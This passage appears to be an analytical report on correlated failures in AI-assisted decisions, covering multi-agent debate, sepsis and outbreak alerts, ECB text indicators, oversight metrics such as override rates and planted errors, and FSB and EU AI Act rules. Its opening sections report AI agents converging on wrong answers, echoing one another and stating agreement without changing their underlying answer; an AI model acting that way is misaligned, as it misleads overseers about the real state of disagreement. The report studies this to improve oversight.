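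AI agents that debate a question can easily agree on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents initially disagreed. After three rounds of debate, they all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (24%). On engineering questions, stopping the debate as soon as all agents agreed gave the right answer 82.6% of the time. By comparison, three independent reviewers who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions are right in 98% of the cases where they agree. Someone who treats the agents as independent reviewers would therefore expect about one in 65 unanimous answers to be wrong, when more than one in six were wrong on the engineering questions.

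AI agents can lose dissent in much the same ways as people. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that disagreements often collapse because agents echo one another without giving reasons, although groups of three resisted this better than pairs. Training probably contributes, since developers reward models for being agreeable to users. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites research in which debate lowered accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

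An agent may also state agreement without having changed its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) therefore separately measures what an agent says, which answer it would give, and the probability it assigns to each option. Nobody can measure those probabilities directly in a human committee, so lost dissent may be easier to study in machines than in people.

An institution is at risk when the final report hides a dispute between AI agents. If three agents split two to one and then all agree, the official who reads their conclusion sees three votes in favour. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that a monitoring system that treats agreement as a sign of reliability will approve the cases it should question.

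Some evidence suggests that people don't simply count their advisers' votes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. They were slightly more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. When predicting incomes, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one. AI advice made people more confident, but having more advisers didn't increase their confidence further.

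### Following an objection from start to finish

Most of these trials measured only the final decision or how people felt about it. To find out where dissent disappears, researchers would have to follow each objection from the moment it forms. They could give one member of a group evidence that the software's advice is wrong, then record that person's private opinion before and after seeing the advice, what they tell the group, and what the group decides.

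An experiment could give some groups no advice, some advice alone, and some advice along with an artificial objector. If software mainly stops people from forming a different view, their private opinions should change as soon as they see the advice. If it mainly makes them keep quiet, they should keep their private opinions but not voice them in the discussion. In half of the groups, researchers could fine people more for wrongly overriding advice than for following wrong advice, to test the effect of blame. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%, they would need nearly 100 groups of each kind, about twice as many as Córdova and colleagues had.

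A study would have to keep an artificial objector in place for months, because people may gradually come to rely on it to raise objections. Researchers could then remove it without notice and count the objections staff raise themselves. If they raise fewer than similar teams that never had the tool, it has replaced some of their dissent.

Researchers could make the missing comparison between automated and manual schemes if government agencies logged every written objection to an automated scheme, with its date, who answered it and what changed. The comparison could then include warnings that officials heeded. Such a log would have shown in 2017 that Australian officials had received the same legal objection several times, though it would not have made them act on it.

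## Do decision tools catch weak signals in practice?

Lawyers warned about Robodebt, but other failures begin with signs that nobody notices, and the resilience position depends partly on software detecting them. Hospitals are the best place to check whether it does, because many have used early-warning software for years and record which patients later fell ill. Health agencies and central banks also search news reports for signs of outbreaks and crises, but they have far fewer events to learn from.

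### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is a real danger. A detector flags 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are real and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is

90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

so fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are right. Catching every real case would raise the precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%.

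A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first detector's. If an equally accurate detector with independent errors checks every flagged case, both flag 81 real cases and about 250 harmless ones, which gives a precision of 24%. If the second detector makes the same mistakes as the first, precision stays at 1.8%.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to ignore alarms because most are false. At a precision of 1.8%, a nurse who checks 30 alarms has a 59% chance of finding no real case. If each check takes ten minutes, staff spend more than nine hours on checks for every real case they find. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* quotes researchers who say that users of most hospital alert systems respond to only 6–45% of alerts. If staff chose at random which alerts to answer, a detector with 90% sensitivity would lead them to between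 5% and 41% of real cases.

A more sensitive detector can make a hospital miss more real cases if the extra false alarms lead staff to answer a smaller share of alerts. Suppose a hospital lowers the alarm threshold, which raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% but cuts the share of alerts that staff answer from 40% to 30%. Staff would then respond to about 29% of real cases, down from 36%.

### Sepsis alerts

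In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs and can be fatal. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have a strong reason to use software to look for it. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to many American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of them adopted.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that first version on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. It caught only 183 cases in which doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert. This is the most relevant figure for weak signals because staff were already treating the other patients it caught.

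Epic had reported much better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. The first model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise the alarm because a doctor already suspected an infection.

Later tests of the first version mostly supported the Michigan result. A standard measure of such models is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined data on 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83.

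The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is clearly better than the first. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, precision was 13–26%, about twice the first version's. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

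In those precision figures, a patient counts as a success if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold, even days earlier. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees a high one wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Only 2–4% of high scores preceded sepsis within four hours. Over 12 hours, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

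The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If the model can't warn about any of them, it catches between 42% and 54% of all cases.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. Each of the four health systems had adjusted it to its own past patients, and the threshold score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's threshold would miss many more cases. The model also seemed to work better on infections patients had when they arrived than on those that began in hospital, which are often harder for doctors to recognise too.

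A rival system called TREWS has had more favourable results. In five hospitals over two years, it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

| | Epic's first version, Michigan | Epic's second version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60%, set by the researchers | 82% |
| Share of alerts that were right | 12% of stays with an alert | 13–26% of visits with an alert | Staff confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated |
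| Effect on deaths | Not tested | Not tested | 18.7% fewer after prompt confirmation, but not randomised |

The columns use different definitions of sepsis and of a correct alert, so the table can't show exactly how much better TREWS is. But TREWS users responded to far more alerts than usual.

### Whether the alerts save lives

The TREWS figure of 18.7% compares patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts they did not. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates this comparison at serious risk of bias, because staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill.

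An example shows how large such a bias can be. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on deaths. On good shifts, 10% of patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts promptly. On understaffed shifts, 15% die and staff confirm 40% promptly. If each kind of shift has 100 patients, each with one alert, 14 of the 120 patients with prompt confirmation die (11.7%), as do 11 of the other 80 (13.8%). Prompt confirmation would then appear to cut deaths by 15%. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only those the hospitals had recorded. The bias could also run the other way, since staff may confirm alerts sooner for patients who are obviously ill, and those patients are more likely to die.

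Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces alerts avoids that problem but creates another, because death rates also change for other reasons. Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2026), in *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*, studied 607,980 patients with serious infections in three English hospital groups. Deaths fell in all three after they introduced sepsis screening tools. After the researchers allowed for earlier trends and differences between patients, only one group showed a significant fall, with the odds of death down by 14%. The English tools mostly apply simple rules to measurements such as pulse and temperature, though that group's alert also used blood tests, so the study provides little evidence about machine learning.

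Larger gains came when alerts went straight to people who could act on them. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes 11 American hospitals where another Epic model notified emergency response teams when a patient reached the highest risk category. Teams went to 37.5% of high-risk patients, up from 25.3%, and the death rate in this group fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The hospitals also trained their staff, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the software. One of the researchers credited "the partnership around the algorithm", which fits the view that the outcome depends on the surrounding institution.

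Randomised trials give better evidence. The largest on sepsis screening, led by Yaseen Arabi in Saudi Arabia, was a stepped-wedge trial, as Critical Care Reviews explains. In this design, all wards start without alerts and switch them on at different times, in random order. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) reports that the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was about 15% lower when the alerts were on. Patients with an alert were more likely to get fluids and a blood test for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis. The alert relied on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, so this trial supports early warning in general more than it supports AI.

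*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a similar test using heart traces, a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Software warned physicians about patients it predicted were likely to die, and fewer patients died when physicians received the warnings. A smaller trial in Thailand found that sepsis patients were treated faster with machine-learning alerts. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care.

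Alerts for sepsis and heart disease can save lives when staff respond to them, but both conditions are familiar and doctors know how to treat them. A warning about an unfamiliar danger is harder to recognise and act on.

### Outbreak alerts and the response to them

On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, a system at Boston Children's Hospital that scans news and social media, automatically issued an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, China, and rated its seriousness 3 out of 5. About half an hour later, ProMED, a network whose human editors share reports of outbreaks, published a more detailed notice, which an epidemiologist had started preparing hours earlier. The Canadian company BlueDot warned its clients the next day.

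The HealthMap software was quick, but it spread a signal that people had already found. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed cases of the disease, and an official notice about them had leaked online.

The timing of governments' responses differed by much more than half an hour. Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, after a health official read about the outbreak on an online forum. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January, a month after the first alerts. Since the 1990s, Canada had run one of the first systems for finding outbreaks in news reports. Its analysts saw the reports from Wuhan, but the system issued no formal alert.

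In this case, faster detection would have helped little unless governments had also acted faster. It could help more in a place with fewer doctors or less internet access, where an outbreak might go unreported for weeks. Software that detected unusual medicine sales or local rumours there could give the first warning.

### Central banks and the search for risks in text

The ECB has tried to measure warnings of financial trouble in the news. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, May 2026) describes an indicator called SPOT, short for the severity and probability of triggers. A trigger is an event, such as a war or a sudden policy change, that could expose a weakness in the financial system. The ECB already had measures of these weaknesses but assessed triggers mainly through discussion.

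SPOT uses about 1.1 million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005. A language model selects those mainly about economics or finance, then checks whether each describes an event that could severely harm the euro area within a year. If so, it scores the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3 and multiplies the two. An article without such an event scores zero, and the indicator is the average score of all selected articles.

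The indicator peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the 2011 euro area debt crisis, the 2020 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It also improved a statistical estimate of how bad the worst tenth of outcomes for economic growth would be a year ahead, and did so by more than established measures of geopolitical risk, policy uncertainty and market stress.

Hindsight may explain some of this success. The model, GPT-4o mini, was trained on text written up to 2023, so its reading of a 2007 article may reflect later text about the crisis that followed. Fell and colleagues wrote their instructions to limit this effect but say they only partly solved the problem. Readings from 2025 and 2026 don't have this problem, because the articles were written after the training text. The indicator rose in both years, first with trade tensions and then with the war in the Middle East,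 but its rise during the war doesn't show that it gave any warning beforehand.

An average is also a poor way to find a weak signal. Suppose the model selects 2,000 articles in a month. If one journalist finds a serious danger that nobody else has seen, and the article gets the highest score, 9, it raises the indicator by 0.0045. If 200 articles discuss a moderate danger and each scores 4, they raise it by 0.4, about 90 times as much. SPOT therefore measures how widely journalists share a worry, and investors who read the same newspaper may already share it. The ECB could look for isolated warnings by listing the highest-scoring articles on subjects that few others mention, but most of those would be false alarms.

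Central banks also use language models to read their own reports. Fell and colleagues applied one to 43 issues of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review*, and it found more concern before the 2008 crisis than two simpler methods did. Martin, Klacso and colleagues studied reports from seven central banks in Central, Eastern and Southeastern Europe, plus those of Austria's central bank and the ECB. Such work can show that a bank's tone has changed or that two chapters contradict each other, but it can't reveal a danger that the bank's staff never wrote about.

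Fell and colleagues recommend using these tools to supplement expert judgement and stress tests. They tested whether SPOT was related to later downturns but did not test whether any supervisor acted differently because of it.

### Dangers that are not in the record

A trained model weights signs by how well they separated dangerous cases from harmless ones in the past, so a sign that never did gets no weight, even if it is the best clue to a new danger. For example, many people with COVID-19 lost their sense of smell. A hospital model trained before 2020 would have had no basis in its data for treating this as a warning, and most such models had no input for it. Cecchetti and colleagues have the same concern about financial models, which are trained on few extreme losses.

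Google's attempt to track flu through internet searches failed partly because the system had learned from searches that rise in winter, some of which had little to do with flu. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived in spring. In early 2013, it estimated about twice as much flu-like illness as official figures showed.

A model may also raise many alerts in response to a new danger but label it as an old one. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model around the start of the pandemic. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that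 doesn't explain why the total number of alerts rose.

The model had detected a problem, but its alerts were for sepsis, and hospitals had designed their response mainly for bacterial infections. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure how many of the alerts were correct.

Supporters of early-warning software point out that anomaly detection doesn't need examples of the danger, because it learns what normal data look like and flags departures from them. But most unusual events are harmless. Suppose a supervisor's software flags the most unusual 1% of trading days, or about 2.5 days a year. If a financial crisis occurs once in 43 years, as Danielsson estimates, the supervisor gets more than 100 alarms for each crisis. Software that watches 1,000 measures this way would raise about ten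 alarms a day when nothing is wrong.

Language models may be able to reduce that number, since they can read what doctors or journalists wrote about an unusual event and look for a harmless explanation. They would also reject some real warnings, because a new danger often has a harmless explanation at first, such as ordinary pneumonia in Wuhan.

### Scenarios written by software

Institutions can also invent events that are not in the historical record and test how they would cope. Banks already do this in stress tests, but scenario writers tend to start from past crises. Software could combine conditions that have never occurred together. *AI trained on fundamentals says which stocks will crash in sync* (Mannix, 2026) reports on a neural network that estimates how closely shares move together without using their past returns. A bank could use such estimates to test a portfolio of newly listed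 companies, which have few past prices.

More varied scenarios improve resilience only if they lead someone to change a plan, and there is very little evidence that they do. The planning tools that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose do not exist yet, and Payne's simulated nuclear crises had no human players. In the closest evidence, Chiang and colleagues tested four versions of an artificial devil's advocate, and one made groups slightly more accurate. However, the devil's advocate challenged a prediction about a known case, which is easier than persuading a bank to spend money preparing for a crisis that may never come.

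Success would also be hard to detect. Fell and colleagues point out that a warning can look wrong afterwards because people acted on it. If a bank reads a scenario, sells a risky investment and avoids a loss, its accounts show only that it gave up some profit. Researchers would need to compare such banks with similar ones that never saw the scenario.

### A test with planted outbreaks

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning hospitals to three groups. In the first, the software would run but nobody would see its alerts. In the second, ordinary staff would see them. In the third, the alerts would go to a team with the time and authority to respond. The researchers would fix the software and its thresholds in advance, so that nobody could adjust them with hindsight.

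If deaths fell in both the second and third groups, the software would be useful in ordinary conditions. If they fell only in the third, the response would matter more than the alert. The researchers would need about 5,800 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sepsis deaths from 10% to 8.5%. At the sepsis rate in the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, that means roughly 180,000 hospital visits per group. The trial would need even more visits because patients in the same hospital have similar outcomes. Where hospitals refuse to randomise, researchers can compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold, as *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) did.

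To test how the software and staff respond to new dangers, the researchers would also plant artificial outbreaks in hospitals' surveillance data, but not in the records doctors use for treatment. Each outbreak would combine symptoms in a way that neither the software's designers nor the staff had seen. Staff would know that such exercises took place but not when. The researchers would record the dates when the software raised an alert, a person investigated it and someone decided to act, and would count the false alarms in between.

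Researchers would then compare which outbreaks each hospital missed. If hospitals with visible alerts caught more outbreaks, and caught them sooner, that would be the evidence the resilience position now lacks. If the hospitals with visible alerts all missed the same outbreaks, while those without them missed different ones, the software would have made a joint failure more likely, even if it raised the average number caught.

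## Which indicators and safeguards work before a failure?

Planted outbreaks would test hospitals during a trial, but a hospital or a bank also needs warning signs that it can find in its everyday records. Those records can include what the software advised, what staff decided and when. With an audit to establish which decisions were wrong, an institution or its supervisor could calculate six indicators:

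| Indicator | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Provider concentration | Square each provider's share of the decisions that use AI advice, then add up the squares | Dependence on one source of advice |
| Joint error rate | Divide the number of audited cases that several institutions all got wrong by the number of audited cases | Institutions that fail on the same cases |
| Split override rate | Calculate how often staff overrode right advice, and separately how often they overrode wrong advice | Blind acceptance |
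| Time to decision | Take the median time from advice to decision | Reviews too short to be real |
| Alternatives recorded | Calculate the share of decisions for which staff wrote down an option that the software hadn't suggested | Early closure |
| Objections | Count objections per 100 decisions, and the share that someone answered before the decision took effect | Lost dissent |

These indicators have no track record of predicting joint failures, and each can mislead, so a bad figure is a reason to investigate rather than a forecast.

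Provider concentration is 1 when everyone uses the same provider and close to 0 when there are many small ones. An analyst who counts brands instead of the underlying models can underestimate it. If ten software companies each advise on a tenth of all loans, concentration by company is 0.10. But if seven of them build on the same language model and the other three each use a different one, concentration by model is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52.

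The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes high concentration among suppliers of cloud services, hardware and underlying models. An analyst should therefore calculate the concentration figure separately for each. The FSB also warns that a supplier may change the model behind a product without adequate notice, so the figure can go out of date. The figure also does not measure whether different models make the same mistakes. In Kohli's artificial markets, the fragility index was a much better guide to the worst falls than concentration was.

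Time to decision is easy to measure but hard to interpret. One insurer in the FSB's report gets about 4,000 requests for quick quotes a month. Preparing an assessment used to take one to three days, but software now drafts it in about 45 seconds and underwriters review the draft. The FSB doesn't report how long that review takes, which is what this indicator would measure. A median review time of 20 seconds would be alarming if each file had ten pages. But a doctor who has already examined a patient may need only seconds to accept a correct diagnosis, and a long recorded time may only mean that someone left the file open over lunch.

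Staff can easily fake a record of alternatives, because if a form requires one, they may type anything or ask the software for a suggestion. The number of alternatives that led someone to order a test or check a fact is more informative. A lack of objections may mean that staff agree or that they are afraid to object, and an anonymous survey could help show which. If staff use an artificial devil's advocate, the log should have separate counts for its objections and people's.

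### Two banks with the same override rate

The FSB suggests that firms track when people override AI recommendations. For AI agents, it also suggests investigating cases where people consistently approve recommendations without changes, which it calls rubber-stamping. But an override rate can't distinguish rubber-stamping from justified trust. In this invented example, the same 1,000 people apply for loans at two banks that use different software, and auditors later establish the right decision for each application:

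| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, staff followed it | 975 | 890 |
| Advice right, staff overrode it | 5 | 10 |
| Advice wrong, staff followed it | 5 | 90 |
| Advice wrong, staff overrode it | 15 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both banks have an override rate of 2%. Bank A's is low because its advice was wrong only 20 times. Staff caught 15 of those errors (75%). Bank B's advice was wrong 100 times, and staff caught only 10 of those errors (10%). Each decision is a yes or a no, so overriding correct advice creates an error. Counting these, Bank A made 10 wrong decisions and Bank B made 100. Bank B's staff corrected 10 errors and introduced 10 new ones, so the bank would have made the same number of wrong decisions if they had always followed the advice.

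The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the share of advice that is wrong, c is the share of wrong advice that staff override, and f is the share of right advice they override. A manager who knows only that the result is 2% can't work out c. Looking at cases where the advice was right doesn't help, because careful and careless staff both accept it. Only cases where the advice is known to be wrong can show whether staff would catch an error.

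Because both banks judged the same people, the auditors can also calculate a joint error rate. If the banks' errors were independent, both would misjudge 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 1 applicant. If both misjudge eight, the joint error rate is 0.8% instead of 0.1%, and Bank B also misjudges most of the people Bank A misjudges. Some of the excess may come from applications that any bank would find hard, so the auditors should compare the result with a baseline that accounts for difficulty.

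Real audits are less complete, because a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. The bank can therefore identify wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals. Wrong advice is also harder to find when most advice is good. Bank A would have to audit about 1,000 decisions to find 20 pieces of wrong advice, while Bank B would need to audit only about 200.

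### Planting known errors

An institution can get an answer sooner by planting errors. It attaches wrong advice to past cases with known outcomes and mixes them into the normal queue. If each bank planted 20 such cases, staff at Bank A should catch about 15 and staff at Bank B about two.

Airports already run a similar test during normal work. Software adds images of fictional weapons to X-ray pictures of real luggage, and screeners learn straight away whether they missed one.

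Where possible, the planted error should be one the model really made, because an invented one may be easier to spot. Planted errors should also be rare. If a tenth of the queue is fake, staff may look harder than usual, and the test will then overstate how many real errors they catch. At one planted case in every 200, a department needs 4,000 decisions to get 20 results, which would take the insurer with the quick quotes about a month.

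If a hospital tested a doctor by giving false advice about a real patient, it would endanger that patient, who had not agreed to the test. Using past or fictional cases avoids this, but they still take up staff time, and a fictional emergency could delay the response to a real one. Someone who knows about the test must therefore be able to stop it, and must remove each planted case before anyone orders treatment, moves money or fires a weapon. Where decisions take effect immediately, as in fast trading, the institution can safely run the test only in a simulator, where staff may behave differently because they know nothing is at stake.

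Staff can agree in advance to be tested with planted cases without knowing when the tests will happen. But if managers punish people for their results, staff have a reason to warn one another about the planted cases, and the test then measures how well they recognise fakes.

A supervisor could give the same planted case to ten banks to look for a shared weakness, which no bank could discover by testing only its own staff. If each bank had an independent 30% chance of missing the case, nine or more would miss it only about once in 7,000 cases. If nearly every bank missed several such cases, either the cases were unusually hard or the banks shared a weakness.

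### What the safeguards cost

Few studies compare safeguards in the same setting. In *The Flattening*, a Cambridge University student essay on risk, Hatmi (2026) simulated an organisation whose 200 employees increasingly follow AI advice. In 8% of quarters, a crisis struck just as the AI became less reliable. Without safeguards, average errors fell by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rose by 56%.

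In Hatmi's simulation, spreading AI tools across suppliers and parts of the organisation cut the worst-case exposure by about 15%, and Hatmi estimates that a company could arrange this in weeks. Having employees record their own judgement before seeing the AI's cut it further, but would take months of reorganisation. This safeguard also helped least where the danger was greatest, with a reduction of 38% for an investment bank in London but only 22% for a shared-services office in Bangalore. Hatmi attributes such differences to people who think alike still following the majority after writing down their own view, and to less skilled staff possibly judging worse than the AI. These figures depend on the assumptions in the simulation, which Hatmi calls a stress test and not a forecast.

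Other evidence comes from very different settings, so it supports only a rough comparison:

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Varied models | Simulations in which variety limits the damage from one faulty provider, but not from errors that models share | More contracts, and sometimes a less accurate model |
| Independent second review | Better diagnoses when researchers combined separate answers from physicians and models | Staff time for each case |
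| Mandatory pauses | Simulated markets in which slower selling reduced the worst falls | Delay, which can be dangerous in an emergency |
| Protected objectors | Small experiments with mixed results, and inquiries into warnings that officials ignored | Time spent answering mistaken objections |
| Ability to work without the system | Indirect, from doctors who found fewer growths without AI after they had started using it | Regular practice and spare staff |

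Independent second review is the safeguard with the strongest evidence, and an institution can limit the extra work by reviewing only some cases, as the MASAI trial did with the riskiest mammograms. But if a hospital lets the software choose which cases get a second review, it won't catch the software's confident errors. It should also send a random sample of cases to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the software's advice.

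Using another model as the reviewer is cheaper. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, some members of the International Organization of Securities Commissions are experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. However, Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models that resemble them. Comparing outputs, as the FSB advises, helps most when the other model uses different data or methods.

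A mandatory pause gives people time but no new information. Five minutes for each of 1,000 decisions adds up to 83 hours, but reviewers could spend that time rereading the same outdated entry, as may have happened with the school in Minab. Pauses are more promising in markets, where delay can help by spreading out sales, as it did in Kohli's simulation. Cecchetti and colleagues propose stronger circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price movement.

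A right to object does little if managers can ignore the objection, as the Australian and Dutch benefit scandals showed. A stronger rule would stop a decision from taking effect until someone outside the project had answered the objection in writing. This would let a single employee hold up a decision, so the person answering would need a deadline. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* suggests that firms keep evidence of why they were right to rely on AI in each important decision. An objector could then dispute that evidence instead of the software's general record.

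Staff can lose the ability to work without the system while everything appears normal. The FSB mentions manual work as a possible fallback if a supplier fails. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation* objects that the proposed practices include no check on whether staff can still do the work, and recommends drills with the AI switched off.

If the insurer's underwriters needed half an hour to prepare each quick quote by hand, the 4,000 monthly requests would take 2,000 hours, the work of about 13 people. With only four underwriters left, the insurer could handle less than a third of the requests. A drill would reveal that shortage and whether the four still made good decisions.

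### The Financial Stability Board's requests

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) identifies direct and proxy indicators of AI use and the weaknesses it creates. The indicators cover six areas, including how widely firms use AI and how much they depend on outside suppliers, according to A-Team Insight's *FSB Guidance for Supervisors*. The FSB report also examines whether a few suppliers have become critical and how easily firms could replace them. Many authorities had only begun to monitor these weaknesses and had trouble collecting the data, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

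In June 2026, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 voluntary practices for financial firms, and it published the final version on 15 October. Four practices cover how the whole firm is governed, and eight cover how AI systems are managed from selection to daily use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version lists the loss of staff skills as a risk and adds material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

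The practice on human oversight comes closest to the indicators above. In the consultation version, the FSB wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight and checking whether it is effective. For example, a bank could reward staff for the share of planted errors they catch. If it rewarded the number of overrides instead, staff could earn more by rejecting good advice.

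The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, wants the FSB to keep an approach based on principles and proportionate to the risk, and opposes turning the practices into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). Flexibility makes sense for safeguards, since a small insurer and a global bank need different ones, but it makes joint errors harder to measure. A supervisor can't combine records from banks that define an override or an error differently.

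### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

The duty does not apply yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The act does not cover AI that armed forces use only for military purposes.

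Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank that uses the system decides how many files each employee must review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss how difficult it would be to enforce a duty about awareness of the bias. Staff can know about it and still follow wrong advice, so the number of planted errors they catch would be firmer evidence than a warning.

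For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. The two people may still make the same mistake if they look only at the same blurred photograph.

### Which requirements address joint failure

Cecchetti and colleagues observe that current AI rules focus on protecting individuals and shielding firms from legal liability, and may not go far enough on systemic risk. Most of the measures above fit that description:

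| Measure | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act) | Errors in the use of one system |
| Two people to confirm a match (AI Act) | Errors in a single identification |
| Tracking overrides and rubber-stamping (FSB) | Weak oversight at one firm |
| Another supplier or manual work as a fallback (FSB) | One firm's loss of a supplier |
| Monitoring of supplier concentration by authorities (FSB) | Joint failure, mainly through outages |
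| Joint tests with suppliers and exercises for the whole sector (FSB) | Joint failure |

Better oversight at each firm can still reduce joint failure, provided that reviewers use their own information. Fallback plans are less reliable when many firms need them at once. If 50 banks name the same replacement supplier, each plan may be sensible on its own, but the supplier may be unable to take on all 50 in the same week. A supervisor would have to compare the plans to notice this. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the FSB has called for better recovery from disruptions that hit several financial institutions at the same time.

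None of these measures requires anyone to calculate how often institutions make the same wrong decision. The FSB recognises that common models could lead firms to act alike, but it asks each firm to manage its own dependence on suppliers.

Existing exercises could test for such shared errors. Britain's Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group, in which public authorities and financial firms work together, keeps a library of crisis scenarios. The 2026 edition includes one in which an attacker uses AI to create staff accounts and commit fraud. In a new scenario, a widely used model could underestimate the risk of one type of loan for a week. The organisers could record how many banks noticed, whether anyone's objection stopped the lending, and how many banks could assess the loans without the model.
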